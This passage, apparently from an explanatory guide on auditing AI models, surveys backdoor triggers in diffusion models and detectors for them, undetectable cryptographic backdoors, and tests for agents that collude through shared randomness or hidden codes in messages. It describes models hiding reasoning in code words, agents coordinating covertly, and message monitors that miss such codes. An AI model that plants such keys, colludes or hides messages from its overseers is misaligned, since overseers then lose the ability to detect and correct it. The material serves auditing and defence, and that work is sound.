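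This quadratic scaling is worrying because a layer of a few thousand neurons could in principle hold something like a million combined rules. If one of them were "large claim and low account number", it might have no neuron of its own, and an auditor could inspect every neuron without recognising the rule.

### Whether trained networks compute this way

All of these networks are theoretical designs, and researchers still disagree about how far training produces anything like them. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues thought they had found a trained example. Their 50-neuron network learned to approximate 100 simple functions, each of which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and none of the others.

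Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a quirk of the design. A connection that bypassed the neurons mixed a little of every input into every target, and the network relied on that mixture. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing, and also when they took a network trained with mixing and trained it further without it. These were single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained weights, but the evidence against the original reading looks strong.

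Then *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revived the example by training the network to minimise the average fourth power of its errors instead of the average square. The higher power gives large errors more weight, as did the exponent $q$ that led von Oswald and colleagues' networks to use a seed. The network therefore does better with a moderate error on every function than by ignoring half of them. With the fourth power and no mixing, it learned all 100 functions about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions, which resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

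Training can also find a different way to share. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron ended up reading every input, with one of two weights that were typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any one pair, this sorts the neurons into four groups, and a sum and difference of the groups' outputs gives the AND. Here every neuron also gets a constant input of 0.05, and no other inputs are active:

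| Neuron's weights on the pair | Neither active | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B: 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C: −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D: −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A − B − C + D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network kept this arrangement even when Newgas gave it enough neurons for one per pair. So small networks learn to share neurons when they compute, but how they share them depends on the task and on how training scores errors. The trained examples all have one or two layers, and they don't establish how much of a large language model works this way.

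### Interference repeats on every run

Hänni and colleagues' construction chooses each neuron's inputs at random only once, when the weights are set. Nothing is random after that. Interference makes a given reading vary like noise across different claims, but if an auditor runs the same claim again, the interference is identical apart from rounding.

She therefore can't average interference away by running a claim 1,000 times, as she could with the sampler's noise. Suppose a hidden key shifts an internal reading by 0.02, while interference makes that reading vary between claims with a standard deviation of 0.1. If she compares unrelated claims with and without the key, she needs about 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If she takes one claim and changes only the key, most of the interference is the same in both runs and cancels, so she can detect the shift from a single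 pair.

The cancellation isn't perfect, because the key causes interference of its own. The neurons that respond to an account number also serve other features, so changing the number can slightly alter unrelated readings. Even a refund model with no hidden rule may therefore show tiny changes in its scores. These could still flip a claim close to the decision threshold, which would be a fault, but they are poor evidence that somebody planted a rule.

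### Why a successful probe isn't enough

The usual tool for finding a feature is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of neuron outputs fitted to predict some property of the input. The auditor could record the network's activity on a few thousand claims and fit a probe that predicts whether the account number is low. Success would show only that the activity contains this information, which is to be expected because the network has just read the account number.

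Even finding a combined feature is weak evidence of a hidden key. Hänni and colleagues show that a probe can read the AND of any two inputs from a wide enough network with random weights, before any training. The method resembles Newgas's table. Add the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign, then subtract the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. On average, the two groups cancel unless both inputs are active. A probe could therefore find "large claim and low account number" in a network that has learned nothing about refunds.

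Experiments on trained networks have found the same gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. *Causality $\neq$ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In its last layers, a probe could read the count from the parts of the image that contained the objects, but replacing the activity there didn't affect the answer. Replacing the activity at the same places in the middle layers did change the answer, even though the probe did poorly there, so an auditor who relied on probes would have picked the wrong layers.

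*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for whether a language model is processing a true statement. The experimenters broke the probe down into smaller features and switched some of them off. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time. Switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed it only about a third as often.

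The direction a probe finds also depends on how the auditor fits it. In any finite sample, a direction that the network doesn't use will have a small accidental correlation with the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how a probe fitted without a penalty on large weights can exploit such directions and predict well, yet have little to do with what the network uses. Probes fitted with a penalty gave directions close to those that researchers found by searching directly for an effect on the output. Adding the penalty takes no extra effort, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

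A failed probe doesn't rule out a hidden key either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* points out that when a network squeezes many concepts into fewer dimensions, there may be no straight line separating cases where a concept is present from cases where it is absent, even though the network still represents the concept.

### Swapping the trace of a seed between two runs

To show that a model *uses* a key, such as a seed or an account number, the auditor has to change the model's internal representation of that key and check whether the behaviour changes with it.

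1. She picks two runs that differ only in the key and end in different decisions.
2. She records the network's activity in both, at the place where she thinks the key's trace lies.
3. She repeats the first run but replaces that trace with the one from the second.
4. She checks whether the first run now ends in the second run's decision.

She should then do it in the other direction and add controls. Suppose she suspects the refund model of holding every claim whose account number leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 50. She starts from account 1040, which the model doesn't hold, and copies in other traces:

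| Trace copied into the run for account 1040 | Result if the suspicion is right | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| From account 1017 (remainder 17) | Held | Tests whether the trace controls the decision |
| From account 2067 (remainder 17) | Held | Checks that 1017 isn't special for some other reason |
| From account 1023 (remainder 23) | Not held | Checks that not every swap causes a hold |
| A random change of the same size | Not held | Checks that mere disturbance doesn't cause a hold |

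The fourth-power study used a swap like this, moving the activity for one function onto the neurons that belonged to another. In every pair tested, the network's strongest output switched to the other function. This is much better evidence about the mechanism than a low error, which had already misled people once.

The auditor should first change the account number in the prompt, which is simpler than the internal swap and also proves that the output depends on the number. The swap shows where in the network the number affects the output and whether her probe has found the feature the model uses. It also helps when the key isn't a single field she can edit, for example if the model infers the date from several parts of a claim.

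This works for a seed only if the network takes the seed as input, as the transformers trained with one did. An ordinary sampler's seed never enters the network, so there is no trace of it to swap, and replay is the right check.

A swap can mislead whether or not it changes the output. If the output stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. In the counting model, replacing the activity at the special position that collects information for the final answer flipped the answer only when done in the last layers. If the output does change, the swap may have pushed the network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Decodability is Not Causality* guards against this by checking that the altered model still produces coherent output.

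The size of an effect also matters, because a model may barely rely on a neuron that detects a particular feature. Shi and colleagues describe work on neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised a small model's prediction error on French by 8%, but switching off one in a model about 100 times larger raised it by 0.2%.

### A trigger hidden in starting noise

Image generators do take random noise as input. A *diffusion model* starts from an image of pure noise, with each value drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and removes a little of the noise at each step until a picture is left. This makes the starting noise a natural place for a key.

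In a *backdoored* diffusion model, someone has trained the network to respond to a trigger, which is a fixed pattern added to the starting noise, such as a pale square in one corner. Adding the trigger moves the centre of the bell curve at each point from zero to the trigger's value there. The network has learned to carry a scaled version of this shift through the steps and turn it into one particular image, whatever the rest of the noise looks like. Without the trigger, it produces normal, varied pictures.

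An auditor won't stumble on such a trigger by generating pictures. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 noise values. Suppose a trigger raises 100 of them by 1 each, which is one standard deviation. In ordinary noise, the average of those 100 values varies by only about 0.1, so the chance that it reaches 1 is about one in $10^{23}$. Yet the triggered noise looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know which values to check. The sum of all the squared values is normally around 3,072, and the trigger raises it by about 100, which is not much more than the 78 or so by which it typically varies by chance.

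If trusted code draws the starting noise from a logged seed, the auditor can easily check for tampering by regenerating the noise and comparing every value. The trigger does no harm if nobody can insert it. The danger is greatest when users or other programs can supply their own starting noise.

### Recovering the trigger from the shift

To find out whether a model contains such a backdoor, the auditor needs its weights. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first detector for this purpose. It searches for a pattern $\tau$ that the network passes on in the way a backdoored network passes on its trigger. It does this by making the following quantity as small as possible:

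$$\left\|\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[M(\epsilon+\tau)\big]-\lambda\tau\;\right\|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, $M$ is the network's output at the first step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}$ is the average over many draws of noise. The output averages about zero on ordinary noise, so if adding the trigger $\tau$ moves the average away from zero, $\tau$ caused the shift. $\lambda$ is the fraction of the trigger that should remain after the step, which An and colleagues set to 0.5 for the most common type of model. With that value, a trigger that raises one point of the noise by 2 should raise the average output there by about 1.

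The search returns some pattern even for a clean model, so the detector tests the pattern it finds. It adds the pattern to many different samples of noise, generates a batch of pictures, and measures how much the pictures differ from one another and how grainy they are. A backdoored model should produce nearly the same clear picture every time, while a clean model, which was not trained on shifted noise, tends to produce poor pictures that differ.

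An and colleagues tried this on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three types of diffusion model and three published ways of planting a trigger. Accuracy was between 98% and 100%, depending on the planting method. They set the detector's decision rule for these tests using clean models and models backdoored by a different method. Results were similar when they used only clean models to set the rule. They also found that further training on a tenth of the clean data left a backdoor working almost every time, so an operator's assurance that they fine-tuned a model themselves is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

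### How the detection rates held up

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, retested Elijah alongside their own detector, PureDiffusion, on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. They used each planting method's standard triggers and a set of harder patterns.

| Planting method and triggers | Elijah: backdoors caught | Elijah: clean models flagged | PureDiffusion: backdoors caught | PureDiffusion: clean models flagged |
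|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, standard | 89% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, harder | 25% | 50% | 93% | 0% |
| TrojDiff, standard | 43% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| TrojDiff, harder | 16% | 17% | 98% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, standard | 12% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, harder | 8% | 32% | 76% | 4% |

Elijah did very badly in these tests, and on several rows it flagged a larger share of the clean models than of the backdoored ones. Truong and Le blame its reliance on the first step, which ignores what happens to the shift later. That plausibly explains its failures on harder patterns, but not its collapse on standard triggers, where An and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection with the same first-step method. Differences in how each group set the decision rule may be part of the reason. Truong and Le were also testing a competitor to their own detector, PureDiffusion,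 whose figures may well fall when others test it.

PureDiffusion follows the shift through as many as 50 steps and requires the recovered pattern to push the output the same way from different starting noise. It flags a model if the pattern looks unlike ordinary noise or the resulting pictures are too similar. In the hardest tests, one check caught only 52% of backdoored models and the other only 24%, but each caught most of the models the other missed, and together they caught at least 97%. The pattern was still harder to recover when the backdoor had been trained on few triggered examples, and about a quarter of the harder VillanDiffusion backdoors went undetected.

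Given this history, an auditor should measure a detector's detection and false-alarm rates herself rather than trust the published detection rate. To do this, she should build a few backdoored models of the same type as the one under audit, then run the detector on them and on clean models.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that works without the weights but has a narrower purpose. The operator must supply a log of the noise that the network predicts at each step, plus 500 clean examples. Predictions at neighbouring steps are similar on ordinary requests, but the difference between them jumps at certain steps on triggered requests. The detector sets a separate limit on this difference for each step, because the normal variation is much larger at early steps than at late ones.

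Its average accuracy was 86% over five kinds of backdoor, compared with 75% for the next best method, but it fell to about 74% on the two hardest. Most of these triggers were words in the prompt, not patterns in the noise. More importantly, the detector classifies requests, so it can find a backdoor only if somebody uses the trigger while requests are being logged. If one request in 10,000 carried a trigger and 14% of clean requests set off a false alarm, the auditor would have to check about 1,400 alarms per 10,000 requests to find at most one real case.

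### What carries over to language models

Elijah and PureDiffusion depend on facts about diffusion models that mostly have no counterpart in a chatbot.

| Assumption | Diffusion model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The network reads the random input | Yes, as starting noise | Usually not |
| Small adjustments can lead a search to the trigger | Yes, the noise values vary smoothly | Poorly, because a phrase consists of separate tokens |
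| The trigger causes a shift that the model carries from step to step | Yes, by design | No known equivalent |
| The trigger always leads to nearly the same output | Yes, in the standard cases | Sometimes, but the output may be as ordinary as "claim approved" |
| Clean models are available for comparison | Often | Often, though they need to have similar training |

The biggest obstacle is searching for the key. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{51}$ phrases of ten tokens, and, as with the stepwise search over prompts, a phrase that is almost right may give no sign that it is close. Similar outputs are also weaker evidence, since a model that handles refunds routinely gives the same short answers.

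Searching for triggers has nevertheless worked outside image generation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US research programme that set teams a long series of detection challenges. Trigger recovery reached acceptable accuracy in more than half of the rounds. The method assumes a small, consistent trigger, and the report notes that it requires heavy computation and has trouble when several triggers lead to the same output. Some backdoors are provably undetectable, so no search is guaranteed to find them all, but an auditor can directly test any trigger that a search finds.

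Auditors can also look at how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a score from these changes and flags a model whose score exceeds the highest one found among clean models. The score caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models that had trained at a different speed from the reference models. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the score flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 39% of such models would still pass all six about one time in twenty. An auditor who wants to use a score like this on a refund model needs many more clean models, including some trained with different recipes from the reference set.

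## Checking whether several agents share randomness to collude

Several agents can also use a key to coordinate. If they all see the same random value and follow the same rule for using it, they can act together without exchanging messages, so an auditor who reads their messages will find no sign of the coordination.

In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment colluded by letting the phases of the moon decide who would win government contracts, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017). Time's *The Great Conspiracy* describes how each firm knew when to bid high or low, and how the firms took turns bidding low. They had to meet to set up such a system, but after that they only needed a calendar. An inspector who looked at one firm would have seen it win some contracts and lose others.

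### Shared randomness that helps everyone

Sharing a random value is often harmless. The mathematician Robert Aumann described in 1974 how it can help players in a game, and Roth (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria*, illustrates the idea with two drivers who reach a crossing together. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's:

| | Second driver stops | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
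| First driver stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First driver goes | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

If the drivers choose independently and follow the same policy, the only stable policy is to stop with probability 100/101. Going then earns $1 \times 100/101 - 100 \times 1/101 = 0$ on average, the same as stopping, so neither driver can gain by changing policy. They crash about once in 10,000 crossings.

A traffic light that randomly gives one driver green and the other red is much better, because each driver averages 0.5 and they never crash. No pair of independent policies can do this. For example, if each driver independently went half the time, they would crash at a quarter of crossings. Obeying the light is also in each driver's own interest. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so she would lose 100 by going. If she sees green, she knows that the other will stop, and she would give up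 1 by stopping too.

Aumann called such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. Let $a_i$ be the action that the signal recommends to player $i$, $a_{-i}$ the actions it recommends to the others, and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff. Then for every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \mid a_i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) \mid a_i]$$

A player who has seen her recommendation can't gain by ignoring it, as long as the others follow theirs. AI agents could use a shared number in the same way to divide up tasks without doing any of them twice. So before calling a correlation a fault, the auditor has to know which choices the operators wanted to be independent.

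### Comparing joint errors with individual errors

Suppose two agents must both approve every large refund, and each wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent claims. If their errors are independent, a fraudulent claim gets past both once in 10,000 cases. If both agents follow the same draw, they fail on the same claims, and one in 100 gets through. Here is what an auditor would expect from 3,000 fraudulent test claims:

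| | Independent draws | Same draw |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's errors | 30 | 30 |
| Second agent's errors | 30 | 30 |
| Claims on which both err | 0.3 | 30 |

Each agent's record looks the same whether or not the agents share randomness, so the auditor has to compare the records claim by claim. Independent agents would produce three or more joint errors only about 0.4% of the time. Even if the agents shared only a tenth of their draws, she would have a 63% chance of seeing at least three.

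For larger groups, she can count how often everyone makes the same choice. If $n$ independent agents each say yes with probability $q$, they are unanimous with probability

$$q^n+(1-q)^n$$

For four agents at $q=1/3$, this is $1/81 + 16/81$, or 21%. In 20 groups, she would expect about four to be unanimous, with only a 4% chance of eight or more. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-6 Sol groups that shared an identifier were unanimous 91% of the time.

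Colluding agents can also make the same choice less often than independent agents would. If five firms each chose independently to bid low on a fifth of contracts, 41% of contracts would get exactly one low bid. Ten such contracts in a row would occur about once in 7,500 tries, so a cartel whose members take turns bidding low would be detected quickly. This kind of collusion is harder to detect when independent agents would rarely make the same choice anyway. If two independent agents each err on 1% of claims, 74% of tests with 3,000 claims will contain no claim on which both err.

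### A false alarm about real colluders

In 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models began using a small German wiki as a message board, where they shared answers to research tasks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tried to measure their coordination with a permutation test. The test counted pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within a set time, then repeated the count after shuffling the agents' names.

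The code for the first version of the test mistakenly discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and no shuffle could produce more, so the p-value was about 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles allow. After Murtuza fixed the error and narrowed the data, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, significantly *fewer* than expected by chance. Agents mostly made several edits in a row to pages they were already working on.

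Yet these agents had coordinated, and nearly a third of all edits contained the vocabulary they used to do it. The test was therefore measuring something other than coordination. An auditor should run this kind of test in both directions, report the direction of the result, and read some of the messages. Busy pages can also distort the count. Adding eight general pages, including the wiki's front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, because almost every visitor edits such pages.

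### Common causes

Agents can make errors on the same cases more often than chance would predict, even if they don't share random draws or coordinate. Suppose one in ten fraudulent claims is hard to recognise, and two agents each separately miss a random 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each agent misses 1% of fraudulent claims, but both miss the same claim in one case in 1,000, ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

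Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

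Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a fairer baseline than random picking. Take all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong. If the models have error rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, the share in which both should give the same wrong answer is

$$\frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i+p_j-p_i\,p_j}\times h$$

where $h$ is how often two wrong answers from *other* models coincide on the same question. For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with $h=0.5$, this gives 5.6%. If the real figure is 15%, popular wrong answers don't explain all of it.

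Even ordinary pairs exceed this baseline. Tieman and Markou measured the excess on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum). Across 38 models, it averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most structure in common and 0.086 for the pairs with the least. An auditor should therefore compare a suspicious pair with several pairs she has no reason to suspect, rather than with zero. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for another innocent cause, a model's tendency to choose certain answer positions, by shuffling answers while preserving each model's own mix of wrong ones.

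If the auditor can run the agents herself, she can repeat one claim many times, so that differences in difficulty between claims can't explain why the agents err together. Suppose each of two agents errs in 10% of the runs. If their errors are independent, both should err in about 1% of runs. If both err in 8%, something that changes from run to run is affecting both agents.

### Giving each agent its own randomness

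To test whether the agents are coordinating through a shared random value, the auditor uses trusted code to give each agent its own fresh numbers and seeds, and replaces any identifiers they share. She can then give both agents the same fresh number as a check.

| Arrangement | If a shared draw caused the correlation | If the model, prompt or task caused it |
|---|---|---|
| As in service | Correlated | Correlated |
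| Separate numbers for each agent | Correlation disappears | Correlation stays |
| One new number for both | Correlation returns | No change |

The auditor has to replace every shared value. If the agents are using the date to coordinate, as the electrical firms used the phases of the moon, and she leaves the date unchanged, the correlation will remain and she'll wrongly blame the model or the task.

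Correlation that remains may still have a cause other than collusion. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play single-round games with separate seeds and no communication, and told each copy only that the others ran the same model. In two-player games, copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven kinds of game. Copies reason alike, so they often settle on the same action. This is probably also why several smaller models got nearly the worst possible result when the players had to choose *different* actions. The two large commercial models did much better in those games, so success at choosing different actions isn't proof of a secret arrangement either.

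### Replacing one agent with an outsider

Another test is to replace one agent with an equivalent that had no chance to agree on anything with the others. The result depends on which replacement the auditor chooses. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light, and its partner guesses the animal. A correct guess earns both agents 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. The first agent can also give up 5 points to show its partner the animal. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. When it was paired with GPT-5.2, its partner in one game took the light to mean a dog. The Gemini agents had not agreed on a code, but replacing the guessing agent with GPT-5.2 would have made it look as if they had.

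It is therefore better to try two outsiders, provided both can do the task:

| Coordination survives a copy of the same model | Coordination survives a different model | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The pair's private instructions or memory |
| Yes | No | Habits that copies of the model share |
| Yes | Yes | The task, or a signal that everyone can see |

### The partner-outsider test for covert codes

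Denamganaï's *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (October 2026) applied the outsider idea to messages that look innocent but carry a code in their wording. Rewording such a message without changing its meaning should destroy the code. The intended partner should then act differently, while an outsider who never knew the code should not.

1. The auditor takes a logged prompt in which the partner had just received a message, and replays it several times.
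2. She replays it with the message reworded and measures the total variation distance between the partner's actions in the two cases.
3. She does the same with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the partner's model without its private instructions, memory and notes.
4. She subtracts the outsider's distance from the partner's.

Suppose the partner cuts its price in all five replays of the original message and in one of five after rewording. The distance between the two sets of replies is 0.8. With only five replies in each set, some of that distance may be due to chance. If two sets of replies to the unchanged message differ by 0.2, the auditor subtracts that and gets a corrected distance of 0.6. If the outsider's corrected distance is 0, the test result is also 0.6.

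Denamganaï tried this in a simulated auction with three sellers, who valued each lot at 80, and three buyers, who valued it at 100. The sellers could message one another every hour for ten hours. The experiment had five conditions with ten markets each. For comparison, another language model judged whether each market contained collusion, first from only one colluding seller's messages and then from every seller's.

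| Condition | Partner-outsider gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged from one seller's messages | Markets flagged from all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and covert code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
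| Covert code and stated intention | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message monitor didn't help. When it had all the messages, it flagged honest markets more often than markets with only a covert code, because ordinary sellers discussed minimum prices. It never identified the colluding pair.

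The comparison put the monitor at a disadvantage, though. A script wrote the speaker's messages and used the same mix of wordings with and without the code, so nobody could have told the two conditions apart from those messages alone. The experimenter also gave the partner the code in its instructions, and the partner's notes mentioned it in every replayed hour that Denamganaï checked, so an auditor with those logs could have found the code by reading them. The test would be more useful where private material is too long or obscure to read, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a code that agents developed themselves.

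It also can't see several forms of collusion:

- Agents with a joint reward may keep prices high without needing a code.
- A code may lie in *what* a message says, which rewording preserves.
- Copies of a model may share a convention through their weights, in which case the outsider knows it too.
- An earlier message may carry the code, since the test rewords only the latest one.
- Agents that expect the test may behave differently during a replay.

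If agents coordinate through the date or a shared seed, the auditor has no message to reword and needs to use the test with fresh randomness instead.

### Measuring how much a message helps its intended reader

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, ask how useful a message is instead of how it changes behaviour. (*Steganography* is hiding information in something that looks ordinary.) They compare a *receiver*, who may know the code, with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both do a task with and without the message. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are their improvements from seeing it, the normalised *steganographic gap* is

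$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

The gap is 0 when the receiver and the sentinel benefit equally and 1 when only the receiver benefits. In one experiment, a model learned to use code words while tracking a series of coin flips. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points but raised the accuracy of a sentinel that didn't know the code words by only about 4, for a gap of 0.92. A sentinel that knew some of the code words gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

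The auditor doesn't need a sample of innocent messages for comparison, which helps because nobody knows what a model's normal reasoning should look like. But she has to choose the sentinel carefully, because a weak one may gain more than the receiver from any helpful text, which can make the gap negative and hide a code. Giving the sentinel more time to think narrowed the gap, since it sometimes worked out the code.

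The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, but large when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. An auditor who picks the wrong task can miss a code completely. She must also be able to replay the message safely to both readers, and its effect has to show up during the test, so a message that only matters next month would score zero.

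A gap of zero doesn't make a message harmless either. In another experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, then used the tone to decide on the loans. The sentinel could read the tone as well as the model could, so the gap was zero even though the decisions depended on nationality.

The two measures can give different results for the same pair of agents. If a message contains a code that its recipient could use but ignores, the steganographic gap is positive and the partner-outsider gap is zero. A positive partner-outsider gap is therefore better evidence that the recipient took part.

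### Comparing what two agents represent internally

With access to the weights, an auditor can also look for concepts that one pair of agents shares internally and the others don't. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a detector that does this without labelled examples of collusion. In tests with hidden messages, a colluding run scored higher than an honest one 99.1% of the time. Among the runs it flagged, the highest-scoring pair usually divided the agents correctly into colluders and others, but the detector couldn't identify which group was colluding. It did worst when agents had different jobs, such as one developer and three reviewers, because honest reviewers also share concepts when they do the same work.

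## What no test can rule out

Every test so far depends on a key leaving a trace in a model's outputs, weights or messages. Cryptographers have proved that a key need not leave any trace that a tester could find in a feasible amount of time.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on old applications, but the company could still plant a backdoor. Using a secret key, it could turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, and it could sell that service to applicants. The paper proves that such a backdoor can be undetectable to a tester who can only query the model. For a much narrower class of models, it proves that the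 backdoor can be undetectable even to a tester who can read all the weights.

### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

The proof for testers who can only send queries uses *digital signatures*. A signer keeps one key secret for signing messages and publishes another that anyone can use to check signatures. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, even after seeing many others.

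The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the backdoor's owner wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

The altered and original models therefore differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who could efficiently find such an input could also forge signatures, which is assumed to be infeasible. That assumption holds if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on them. The argument applies to any classifier. More queries don't help, because a valid signature, like a secret phrase with 128 random bits, won't turn up by chance.

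A tester who can read the weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but she may notice that the model contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, call it easy to discover by inspection. A refund model has no reason to check signatures, so an auditor could object to one without seeing the backdoor triggered.

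### Weights that look clean

The proof for testers who can read the weights covers a simple kind of network called a *random Fourier features* model. It answers yes or no according to the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, each $g_i$ is a list of random weights that multiply the input's values before the network adds them up, and each $b_i$ is a random offset. Training leaves these random numbers fixed and sets only the $w_i$, which determine how much each cosine counts.

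An honest trainer draws the values in $g_i$ from a bell curve. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks like a bell curve in every direction except a secret one, along which the values bunch into evenly spaced bands. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the cosine's sign. A sum of 2.3, for example, becomes about −2.3, which turns a refusal into an approval.

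The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random draws. The tester sees all the weights and the training data but doesn't know which direction to check, and there are too many to try. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way to tell the two distributions apart would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids, called *lattices*, that underlie the newer post-quantum encryption. By contrast, the triggers that detectors recovered from diffusion models measurably shifted the network's output.

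This backdoor has two weaknesses. Its owner adds the same key every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it. The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem, since old signatures don't help anyone make new ones. The more serious weakness is that the key, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key does, and credits this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

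### A weakness that honest models share

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor whose key lets its owner change an input without noticeably changing the model's output. This could make a model treat a suspicious item like a harmless one.

Suppose a network's first layer multiplies four inputs by the weights 0.7, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and adds the results. Raising the first and last inputs by 1 and lowering the other two by 1 changes the sum by 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0, so the later layers receive the same number. Anyone can find this pattern by trying all 16 combinations of raising and lowering. With hundreds of inputs and many sums, patterns that nearly cancel still exist, but finding a good one is as hard as the lattice problems. The dishonest trainer picks the pattern first and then draws random weights to fit it.

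Honest models contain such patterns too, but nobody knows them. The proof shows that weights drawn to fit a pattern have almost the same distribution as honest weights, provided the layer has far more inputs than outputs. A tester with unlimited computing power could find a pattern, but she would find one in an honest model too. The two models differ in that somebody already knows a pattern in one of them, and the tester can't learn this by inspecting the weights.

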